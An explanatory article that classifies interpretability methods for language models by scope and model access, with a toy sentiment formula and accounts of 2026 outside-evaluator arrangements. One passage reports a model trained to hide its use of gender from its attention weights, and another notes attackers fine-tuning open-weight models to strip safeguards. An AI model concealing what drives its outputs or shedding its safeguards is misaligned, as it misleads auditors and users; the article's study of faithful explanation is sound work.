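# Classifying interpretability methods for language models: single instances or whole datasets, open box or black box

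## What is being explained: text models, their predictions and a worked example

Interpretability methods are techniques for finding out why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or how it behaves in general. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviewed over 110 of these methods for models that process text. It focused on why models make their predictions and left out most of the work on the knowledge models contain.

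Most of these methods can be classified by their scope and the access they require. An instance explanation (often called "local") covers a single output, while a dataset explanation (often called "global") covers a pattern over a collection of inputs. An open-box or "white-box" method requires access to the model's internals, while a black-box method uses only its input text and output. Both distinctions assume some idea of how the model turns text into output.

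### From text to an output

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model gives every possible next word a probability. The units it predicts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but the twelve words of a German title by Einstein break into 27 tokens.

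Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set during training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights.

Software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In a 2025 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin turn "thanks for all the" into 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number identifies a row in a large table, and that row is a list of numbers that serves as the token's starting representation. The model adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's list, and a small network transforms the result. Given "The chicken didn't cross the road because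 it", the list for "it" comes to contain information from both "chicken" and "road".

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it passes an input through its layers. Unlike weights, they change from one input to the next. Each of the 126 layers in Llama 3.1 405B outputs a list of 16,384 numbers per token, so a single token produces about two million activations, even counting only these outputs.

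After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's list by one more table to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size and can be negative, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin show this for the phrase "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four words.

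| Possible next word | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 |

To write text, a program picks one token, usually by a random draw from these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the whole model again. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. Lowering it concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. So if someone asks why a model wrote "the" here, part of the answer may be chance. It is clearer to ask why "the" had the logit or probability it did.

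A sentiment classifier only labels a review positive or negative. The simplest kind measures some features of the review, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results and a constant. Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with six features, including the number of words from a list of positive words (weight 2.5), the number from a list of negative words (weight −5.0) and whether "no" occurs (weight −1.2). For a film review with three positive words, two negative ones and a "no", the sum over all six features and the constant is 0.833. This sum, z, is also a logit. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns it into the probability that the review is positive, here 0.70. A logit of zero gives a probability of 0.5, so the classifier labels a review positive when z is above zero.

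Larger classifiers are often built on an encoder, a network such as BERT that turns text into activations but does not generate text. Developers train it further on labelled examples to predict labels. Most of what researchers have learned about how generative transformers work internally also applies to encoders, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

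A generative model can do the same job without any such training. Jurafsky and Martin give it the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, so which word is more probable depends only on the difference between the two logits. If the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative" is above zero, the answer is "positive". For this task, the outputs of the classifier and the generative model therefore each depend on the sign of a single number.

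### A model that fits on one line

Take a sentiment model with this formula:

z = 0.5 + 2g − n − 3gn

Here g is 1 if the review contains "good" and 0 if it does not, and n is defined the same way for "not". The model classifies a review as positive if z is above 0. No other word affects z, so there are only four cases.

| Review contains | z | Probability of positive | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0.5 | 0.62 | positive |
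| "good" | 2.5 | 0.92 | positive |
| "not" | −0.5 | 0.38 | negative |
| "not" and "good" | −1.5 | 0.18 | negative |

The last term, −3gn, is an interaction, which is zero unless both words are present. Without it, "not good" would score 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5 and count as praise. Designers of older text classifiers wrote such combined features by hand, because scoring words one at a time can't handle negation. Large networks learn huge numbers of these features in training, all unlabeled.

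Suppose a reviewer writes "not good" and wants to know why the model classified the review as negative. In the formula, every review starts at 0.5, and "good" adds 2. "Not" subtracts 1 by itself and another 3 when "good" is also present, so the score falls to −1.5. A developer checking the model might instead want to know how it treats "good" in general. That answer is less simple, because "good" raises the score by 2 in a review without "not" and lowers it by 1 in a review with "not".

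Because the model is so small, either of them could have found this out without seeing the formula, provided that the scores were visible. Four test reviews, one for each combination of "good" and "not", give the four values of z, and the whole formula can be recovered from these by subtraction. The starting value, with neither word present, is 0.5. "Good" alone adds 2, and "not" alone subtracts 1. With both words the score is −1.5, so the interaction is −1.5 − (0.5 + 2 − 1) = −3.

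A tester who is shown only the labels, without the scores, sees positive, positive, negative, negative. The label depends only on whether "not" is present. Adding or deleting "good" never changes it, so the tester would reasonably but wrongly conclude that "good" has no effect on the model's output.

Exhaustive testing also quickly becomes impossible. Deleting different combinations of words from a twenty-word review produces more than a million versions, even without replacing any words. Looking inside the model doesn't easily solve the problem either, because a real system contains billions of weights rather than one line of algebra.

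### Explanation, attribution and faithfulness

An explanation describes, in terms a person can follow, what led a model to an output or how the model behaves over many inputs. Researchers use related terms loosely. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes a traditional distinction in which a model is "interpretable" if people can follow its workings directly, as with the toy formula, while "explainability" means applying a second method to a model too complex to follow directly. Lyu and colleagues, like many others, treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms.

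They do insist on distinguishing the information a model contains from the information it uses. A translation model's activations may contain the grammatical structure of a sentence, and the model may still translate without using it. Finding that structure reveals something about the model but does not by itself explain any of its translations.

An explanation that a person can follow always leaves out some causes. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) adopt the view from social science that a good explanation picks out one or two causes from a possibly infinite number. In their example, a sentiment model gives the correct label, negative, a probability of only 0.18 for the phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". One could ask which words misled the model, which training examples did, or what change to the phrase would make the model label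 it correctly. Each question picks out different causes of the same mistake.

The most common way to show which words mattered is an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) writes it as a list (a₁, …, aₙ) with one number per token, which software can display by colouring the text. There is more than one reasonable way to compute these numbers, and the methods give different scores even on the toy model. Explanations can also be ordinary sentences, or the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer.

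An explanation in any form can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, while plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model reached it, and would have been better off with no explanation.

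The toy model shows how much a plausible explanation can differ from a faithful one. It labels the review "I could not stop laughing" negative, with a score of −0.5. A plausible explanation would be that the reviewer is laughing at the film and not with it, but the formula has no term for laughter. The faithful explanation is that the review contains the word "not". That is a bad reason to call the review negative, but the fault lies in the model, not the explanation. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the general point with a classifier whose explanation highlights "the" and "a" instead of "awesome" and "great". Either the model relies on those empty words, perhaps because of some accident in its training data, or the explanation is unfaithful, and examining the explanation more closely will not show which.

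Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell by eye whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Helping people do their work, which Sun lists separately as utility, does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve even though every highlight was false.

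Lyu and colleagues report a real experiment with this sort of deception. Researchers trained a model to put almost no attention on words like "he" and "she" while it still used gender to make its predictions. Anyone who took the attention weights as the explanation would have concluded that the model was not biased.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that any check of an explanation must be one it could fail, because passing means nothing if no result could count against the explanation. Suppose someone explains the toy model's verdict on "not good" by saying that the model handles negation. This is plausible and fits the case, but it also implies that "not bad" should come out positive. The model gives "not bad" −0.5, so the explanation fails. A narrower explanation that covers only the words "not good" is not ruled out.

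Few explanations of real models would pass every such test. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg think we will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation of a modern network. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary across tasks and regions of inputs. For example, "The word 'good' adds two points" is correct for every review without "not" but has the wrong sign for the rest, so whether it is faithful enough depends on which reviews someone cares about.

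"Faithfulness" can mean that an explanation matches how the model produced its output. In work on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, it often means instead that the output sticks to what the user supplied. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers mix up the two senses. A summary can be faithful to its source document even if the model's explanation of how it wrote the summary is made up.

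### Why sort the methods at all

In practice, classifying the methods helps people choose between them. A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot read its activations, so it cannot use a large share of the methods. A chart of average behaviour is of little use to a customer who wants to know why a system rejected one application, while an auditor looking for a general bias needs more than an explanation of a single decision.

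Classifying methods also helps us compare them fairly. Lyu and colleagues found no agreed measure of faithfulness, and found that results from different studies often could not be compared. A higher score for either of two methods is hard to interpret if one explains single predictions and the other summarises a whole model, or if only one had access to the weights.

A grid also shows where methods are missing. Madsen and colleagues arranged theirs by what the explanation communicates and how much information about the model it requires. The row for explaining a whole class of outputs through concepts, such as film genres, had only one method that works on an already trained model. That method needed full access to the model's internals, and the cells for lesser access were blank.

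## One instance or a whole dataset

An instance explanation requires a model and one input, while a dataset explanation requires a model and a collection of inputs. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write both as a function e that takes a model b and data and returns an explanation. For one input x and the model's prediction y, the explanation is e(b, (x, y)), which holds only for x and inputs very close to it. For a collection of inputs D′, the explanation is e(b, D′), which should represent the whole collection. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call the two kinds "prediction-level" and "dataset-level" interpretation.

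In the toy sentiment model, "good" raises a review's score unless the review also contains "not". An instance explanation for the review "not good" is that "good" lowered the score by 1. If a shop has 100 reviews that contain "good", and 10 of them also contain "not", a dataset explanation is that "good" raised the score in 90% of these reviews. For the same model, the figure would be 30% in a folder of 100 complaints that contain "good" if 70 of them also contain "not". A dataset explanation is therefore incomplete without a description of the inputs it covers.

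### "Global" is a broader term

Most researchers say "global" instead of "dataset", but a global explanation doesn't have to involve any data. Madsen and colleagues point out that "simply print all weights" would count as a global explanation, though arguably the least abstract one possible. Burkart and Huber write such explanations as e(b, ∅), with the empty set in place of the data. Their example is a linear regression, whose weights anyone can read without running the model. The toy model's formula is also a global explanation that needs no data.

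The formula covers every possible review, but the shop can't work out from it alone how often "good" raises a score, because that depends on how often customers write "not". The shop could estimate this from a sample of reviews, but the sample wouldn't reveal the interaction between the two words if no review in it contained both.

Published definitions of "global" differ. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of language-model interpretability, defines a global explanation as one that covers the entire data distribution. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) defines it as an explanation of the model rather than of input samples, and counts studies of single neurons as global.

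*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) gives a more formal definition, in which local and global explanations differ only in the region of inputs they cover. Both are simple models that closely approximate the complex one. A global explanation covers all inputs relevant to the task, while a local explanation covers a ball around one input x*, written B_r(x*) = {x : d(x, x*) ≤ r}, where d measures distance and r is the radius. For text, d might count the words added or removed to turn x* into x.

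The radius r determines how far a local explanation reaches. For the one-word review "good", the statement "'good' adds 2" is true at r = 0 but has an exception at r = 1, because adding one word can turn the review into "not good". If the radius were large enough to include every relevant input, the explanation would be global.

### Explaining a model, an output's origins or the data itself

"Dataset explanation" can also mean things that have little to do with a model's behaviour over a collection of inputs. Training-data attribution, for example, looks for the training examples that led a model to produce a particular answer. It searches a dataset but can explain a single output, so Madsen and colleagues list it under local explanations. Training data can also serve as an ordinary sample of inputs, and Burkart and Huber note that global methods often use it that way. In that case, the researcher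 runs the model on the training texts instead of tracing an output back to them.

Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, use "dataset explanation" in another sense, to mean using a language model to find and describe patterns in data. The aim is to understand the data rather than the model. One method they discuss, iPrompt, searches for a prompt that makes a language model accurately predict some pattern in a dataset, and the prompt then serves as a description of the pattern. The terminology is confusing even within one researcher's work, since Chandan Singh also co-wrote the 2019 paper in which "dataset-level" referred to what a model had learned. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, a later version of the 2024 paper, uses the terms "instance-level" and "model-level" explanation and keeps "dataset explanation"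 for the analysis of data.

A medical example from Murdoch and colleagues shows why it matters whether an explanation describes a model or the world. Researchers trained a model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, and found that it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. This finding described the model correctly and matched a real pattern in the records, because the asthma patients had received aggressive treatment. But asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have put those patients at risk.

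### Søgaard's criterion

In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) proposed classifying methods by how they work rather than by what their explanations cover. A method is global if it includes an "inductive function", a step that fits parameters by minimising some error over the model and a sample of inputs, and local otherwise.

The test works well for probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from the model's activations. A trained probe can label the words of a single sentence, but its labels still depend on its training sample. If that sample was unrepresentative, all the probe's later labels are suspect. Søgaard therefore classifies probes as global.

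LIME, a widely used method, is harder to classify. It explains one prediction by fitting a linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Søgaard lists it as local, as most surveys do. But he also gives linear approximation as an example of an inductive function, so his definition, read literally, makes LIME global.

Søgaard defends the local label in a footnote against a different objection. LIME's inventors described how to combine its explanations of many inputs into a summary of the model, which might make the method seem global. Søgaard answers that people can apply any local method to many inputs without making it global. That is fair, but it doesn't address the fitting within each LIME explanation.

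He could rescue the classification by counting only fits to a representative sample of inputs. He does note that global methods typically need one, and LIME's altered copies all come from a single text. Burkart and Huber draw the line there in their account of surrogate models, simple models fitted to imitate complex ones. For local and global surrogates alike, they choose the simple model w that minimises

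(1/|X|) Σ S(w(x), b(x)),

where the sum runs over a set of inputs X, and S measures how far w and the complex model b disagree on each one. For a global surrogate, X is the training data or another representative sample. For a local surrogate such as LIME's, X is a neighbourhood of one input. Both involve fitting, so only the choice of inputs separates them.

Whether LIME counts as local or global matters because Søgaard goes on to derive that only global methods can be unfaithful. On his account, a local method reads off a quantity and doesn't imitate anything. But LIME imitates the original model with a linear one, which can be a poor match even close to the input being explained. So either LIME is global or a local method can be unfaithful.

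The criterion has other odd results. A challenge dataset is a set of test inputs built around one difficulty, such as negation. Søgaard classifies it as local because using it involves no fitting and the inputs need not be representative. Yet an error rate over 1,000 negated reviews describes a pattern in the model's behaviour and doesn't explain any one prediction. Printing all the weights involves no fitting either, so a literal reading of the criterion would make that local as well. The criterion is useful for checking whether an explanation relies on a sample that might be biased, but asking which inputs an explanation describes is a better way to find out how much of the model's behaviour it covers.

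### Classes and subgroups

Many explanations cover more than one input but far fewer than all the inputs a model might receive. Madsen and colleagues place one group of these in a separate category, class explanations, which summarise the model with regard to a single output class. For a film-review classifier, a class explanation might describe how much a film's genre affects whether a review is labelled "positive". Work on class explanations continues, especially for images. *UNBOX* (2026) lists three methods that generate descriptions of whole classes.

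Researchers disagree about where to put these explanations. Murdoch and colleagues count explanations of classes and subpopulations as dataset-level. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, call explanations of a group of similar inputs "semi-local" and see a gradual transition from local to global. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, place concept-based explanations between local and global because detecting a concept in one input is local, but the concept's overall contribution to the model's behaviour is global.

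*VINE* (2019) introduced the term "regional explanations" for descriptions of how a model behaves on a significant part of the data, and suggested thinking of them as exceptions to a general rule. The toy model fits this well, since reviews that contain "not" are the exception. Working at this level also has a practical advantage. As the paper points out, nobody could realistically debug a model by reading LIME explanations for 10 random records out of 100,000.

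A group explanation can also be ambiguous. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) notes that an explanation for a subgroup of patients is global if the subgroup counts as a population of its own, and local if it is a set of individual explanations grouped together. Ten separate explanations for ten patients imply nothing about an eleventh. A claim such as "For patients over 60, the model relies mainly on blood pressure" also covers new patients over 60, and one of them could show that it is wrong. An explanation that makes this sort of claim about a class or subgroup is a dataset explanation with a smaller D′.

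### What counts as one instance

A sentiment classifier gives each review one label, but other models make several predictions about the same text, so it makes more sense to think of an instance as a prediction than as a text. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) presented a toolkit for explaining predictions, and one of its examples is a model that tagged three names in a sentence. The toolkit treated the tags as three instances. For each one, it deleted as many words as it could without changing the tag. The word "named" was enough for the model to tag a person, "at" was enough for an organisation, and "in downtown" was enough for a location. A single explanation for the whole sentence would not have shown which words were enough for which tag.

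A language model makes a prediction for every token it writes, which can mean hundreds in a single answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) takes the whole answer as the unit. For a prompt x and an answer y₁, …, yₙ, it adds up the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities:

log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each prompt token then gets a score for its contribution to the sum of the answer tokens' log probabilities. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum reflects how likely the model was to write exactly this answer. Choosing to explain a single token or the whole answer also changes what counts as the input. The first nine tokens of an answer are part of the input when the tenth token is being explained, but part of the output when the whole answer is.

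Because programs usually pick tokens at random, the same prompt can also produce many different answers. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) presents a method for such systems. It replaces parts of a prompt with underscores to find small sets of words whose removal pushes a classifier's score below a threshold. This can show which words in the prompt lead to a certain kind of output, but it doesn't explain the exact wording of any one answer. It is still an instance explanation because it concerns a single prompt, even if checking it requires generating many answers.

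Conversations add another complication, because a model's earlier replies become part of its later input. In an example from *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), an airline's customer-service model, which can look up and change bookings, tells a customer that their travel insurance will provide a full refund. Standard attribution, applied once to the whole transcript, gives the highest score to a message that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist repeats the attribution on each relevant earlier message the model wrote, stopping at text from the user or the system's instructions. Here it traced the claim back to the customer's health reason for cancelling and to the user ID they had supplied near the start.

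In tests with four models, standard attribution found 11–38% of the original sources and Tokengeist found 82–94%. Language models produced the reference answers for these tests, although three of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100. Tokengeist produces a chain of instance explanations, one for each message along the way, but the whole chain explains only one claim in one conversation.

For agents, the unit of explanation can be an entire run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines an agent's "trajectory" as the complete sequence of messages, including the model's responses and its tools' results. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) also include the agent's internal state at each step. They argue that the trajectory should be the unit of explanation because an agent often fails through a series of decisions rather than one bad output.

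They also compared two ways of explaining failures. Attribution methods, including LIME, could show which broad features of a run, such as error recovery, were associated with success in general, but could not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular run. A language model that read the full record of each run and checked it against a list of possible faults did this better. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, since it had the whole record while the attributions covered only broad features.

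Suppose the model's output shows that an agent repeatedly lost track of a customer's booking. This covers one run but perhaps dozens of predictions, so it is an instance explanation if the unit is a run and a dataset explanation if the unit is a step. Either is reasonable as long as the unit is clear. Chaduvula and colleagues also found that this kind of inconsistent tracking was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. That finding is a dataset explanation with either unit, because it describes a pattern across many runs.

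## Open box or black box

An open-box method reads or changes a model's gradients, activations or weights, while a black-box method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The labels describe the access a method requires, so a developer with full access to a model can still use a black-box method on it. Customers who can only send text to the model can't use open-box methods.

Black-box access varies in how much of the model's output a tester sees. Neither tester of the toy sentiment model looked inside it, but only the one who saw its scores could recover its formula.

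### Grades of access

Someone who sees only a language model's text can estimate a word's probability by running the same prompt many times and counting how often the word appears. In the earlier example, "the" had a probability of 0.33, and its share of 1,000 runs would usually fall within three percentage points of that. A word with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly not appear in those runs.

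A service that returns probabilities gives the exact figure in one run. Probabilities reveal everything about the logits except their overall level, because adding 5 to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged. For example, the logarithm of 0.33 minus the logarithm of 0.44 is about −0.3, which is also the difference between the logits of "the" (0.9) and "all" (1.2). Such differences are enough to study why a model preferred one word to another.

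The next grade is access to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. A user who can also alter these lists can make changes that are impossible in text, such as moving the list for "good" 1% of the way towards the list for "bad". A gradient measures the effect of such tiny changes as the rate at which an output changes when one number in the input changes. Software can calculate this rate for every input number at once.

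Activations show what the model computed in each layer. Someone who has the weights and enough hardware can calculate all of these quantities without the developer's help. They can also intervene by changing an activation partway through a run or by training the model further. In the toy model, for example, setting the interaction term, −3gn, to zero for the review "not good" would raise the score from −1.5 to 1.5 and change the label to positive.

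A person can have some of the later grades of access without the earlier ones. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which outsiders use some open-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The paper also mentions that customers could fine-tune GPT-4o (train it further on their own examples) through Microsoft's Azure service, which let them change a model whose weights they couldn't read.

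Charnock and colleagues warn that even probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. A transformer computes its logits from a final list of numbers. If that list had only two entries, every set of logits would be a mixture of the same two patterns, however large the vocabulary. An outsider who collected enough sets of logits could count the independent patterns to learn the length of the list. Log-probabilities work almost as well, because in each run they differ from the logits only by a constant.

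### Where researchers draw the line

Madsen and colleagues sorted methods into six columns, ordered roughly by how much information they use. "Black-box" methods only run the model. "Dataset" methods also use the training and validation examples, "gradient" methods compute gradients, and "embeddings" methods use the table of word embeddings. "White-box" methods may use anything in the model, and "model-specific" methods also depend on its particular architecture.

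The first column doesn't distinguish access to text from access to probabilities. This matters little for classifiers, which Madsen and colleagues used for their examples, because they normally give each label a probability. It matters more for a chatbot that returns only words. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025), which describes a toolkit for explaining generated text, therefore splits black-box access into "truly black-box", with text alone, and "dark-grey-box", with logits or probabilities. It also divides white-box methods into those that use gradients and those that use attention scores.

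One of the toolkit's methods, MExGen, works in either black-box case because it can measure changes in the output in two ways. It removes parts of a prompt to see how much each part matters. If probabilities are available, it measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. If it has only the text, it generates new answers and measures how similar they are to the original.

Charnock and colleagues use three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities, and their "grey-box" level covers much more than probabilities.

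| What the user can see or do | Madsen and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read output text | black-box | truly black-box | black-box |
| Read probabilities or logits | black-box | dark-grey-box | grey-box |
| Read input embeddings | embeddings | white-box | grey-box |
| Read activations | white-box | white-box | grey-box |
| Compute gradients | gradient | white-box | white-box |
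| Change activations | white-box | white-box | white-box |

The biggest disagreement is over how to classify methods that read activations. Under the definition used here, such a method is open-box even if its user can't change the activations. Because of this disagreement, "grey-box access" could mean seeing a few probabilities or every layer, so it is safer to list what the user can access.

### Training data and checkpoints

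Access to a model's training data is separate from access to the model. The six columns combine the two, and Madsen and colleagues had to add symbols for methods that didn't fit. One symbol marks methods that need the dataset and white-box access but nothing from the columns in between. Another marks methods that need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

Charnock and colleagues treat training data as information about the model, with its own levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, a developer might list the topics it excluded from the data. At the highest, it might let evaluators search the data under controlled conditions. Their table lists checkpoints under black-box access because a tester can send text to an earlier copy of a model just as they would to the finished one, without necessarily seeing its internals.

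Researchers can't tell from the weights alone which examples a model learned from. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes training data along with its models, described how the interpretability company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 had released everything it used in the later stages of training. Commercial developers usually disclose much less. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI scored 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data, because it named only broad sources such as the public internet, partners and users.

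### Three distinctions that people confuse with this one

A model-agnostic method works on any kind of model, while a model-specific method relies on a particular design. Black-box methods are often model-agnostic because they don't use the model's internals, but some only work on certain models. Asking a model to explain its own answer is black-box because it requires only text, but it doesn't work on a classifier that can only output "positive" or "negative". Gradient methods are open-box but work on nearly any neural network.

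Another distinction is between post hoc methods, which explain a model after training, and built-in or "intrinsic" explanations, which depend on a model designed to be interpretable. People often call such models "white-box models". Madsen and colleagues find this term slightly misleading, because often only part of the model is transparent. They give the example of a network that answers questions about a paragraph by first producing a small program, such as find-max-num(filter(find())). A person can read the program but may not know how the network produced it.

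Whether a model is interpretable by design does not determine who has access to its internals. The toy model is simple enough to understand at a glance, but a customer who can only submit reviews has black-box access to it. A researcher who computes the gradients of a trained commercial model uses a method that is both post hoc and open-box.

Finally, "black box" can mean a model that nobody understands. Madsen and colleagues also use it this way when they write that large language models are generally considered black boxes because of their complexity. In this sense Llama 3.1 405B is a black box, although anyone who downloads it can read every weight. A company's secret one-line formula would not be a black box in this sense, because its designers understand it completely, even though its customers have only black-box access.

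### Who has which access at the end of 2026

Most people use commercial models through an app or an API, an interface that connects a model to other software. They receive text and, on some services, token probabilities, so they can apply only black-box methods. Some can also fine-tune a model through the API and test how the new training changes its behaviour, but they can't see which activations changed.

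Users of open-weight models, which developers release for download, can apply every open-box method if they have the hardware. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B alone take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. This access is also permanent. OpenAI warns in its safety documentation for the open-weight gpt-oss models that attackers could fine-tune them to remove their safeguards, and that the company can't revoke access after release.

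Developers have the most access to their own models because they hold the weights, checkpoints and training data. Outside assessors' access depends on their agreement with the developer. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outsiders often had little time and only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, while an EU code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

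Some assessors could use models and read outputs that weren't available to the public. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave outside testers early checkpoints and versions of its models with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations read the models' reasoning directly. This is still black-box access under the definition used here, because the testers were reading what the models wrote.

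In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require some redactions. Employee-like access doesn't necessarily include the ability to read activations or weights.

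A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering access based on what each assessment needs, including checkpoints, source code and training data. The four arrangements differ a good deal.

Goodfire's work is the most clearly described as open-box. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that Goodfire will "analyze model internals". METR will see records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) and will sample outputs from that run's checkpoints. Sampling a checkpoint requires only black-box access, even though the public can't use it.

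Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's access list for the first stage, which includes selected unreleased models, training checkpoints and relevant training data. An assessor with this kind of access can learn a lot about how a company made a model without necessarily reading its activations.

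Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a narrower arrangement. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw reasoning and selected internal evaluations. The lab says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.

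Outside researchers have criticised OpenAI's programme as narrower than the employee-like access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objected that assessors couldn't read the company's internal messages and that apparently only two of the four organisations could interview staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Her objections are about access to the company, which can reveal facts that analysing a model would not, such as a decision by staff not to run a test. An assessor could have all of a model's weights but not this kind of access, or the reverse.

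### The four kinds of method

The table below sorts methods by the minimum model access they need, whatever other data they use. Probabilities count as outputs, so a method that needs them is still black-box. Wei and colleagues made the same choice in their software, which has one black-box category and one white-box category.

| | Black-box method | Open-box method |
|---|---|---|
| Instance explanation | LIME, SHAP, Anchors, Polyjuice | Integrated gradients, Token Highlighter, HotFlip, influence functions |
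| Dataset explanation | SP-LIME, SEAR, behavioural probes, challenge datasets | Structural probes, projections of word embeddings, compositional explanations of neurons |

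## Explaining one prediction from inputs and outputs alone

Someone who can only send text to a model can explain one of its predictions by changing the input and recording how the output changes. Most black-box instance methods work this way, but they differ in which changes they make and how they turn the results into an explanation. Users can also ask a language model to explain its prediction, although checking that explanation usually means changing the input too.

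The toy sentiment model, z = 0.5 + 2g − n − 3gn, makes the methods easy to compare. It scores "not good" at −1.5, "good" at 2.5, "not" at −0.5 and an empty review at 0.5.

### Deleting one word at a time

Leave-one-out deletion removes each word in turn and measures the effect on the score. The attribution for a word w in an input x is

f(x) − f(x without w).

Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the score from −1.5 to −0.5, so "good" gets −1. Deleting "not" raises the score to 2.5, so "not" gets −4.

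Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied an early version of this method to sentiment classifiers. They scored each word by how much removing it lowered the probability of the correct label, so a negative score meant that removing the word raised that probability. "Bonehead" had a negative score in a very positive review that called a film "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". *AISA* (2026), which describes an AI system for safety in highway construction, still uses the method to show which words in an accident report support the predicted category.

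Leave-one-out needs only n + 1 runs of the model for a text of n words, but it misses the effect of words that duplicate each other. In the review "good, really good", deleting either "good" leaves the other in place, so both get a score of 0 even though together they add 2.

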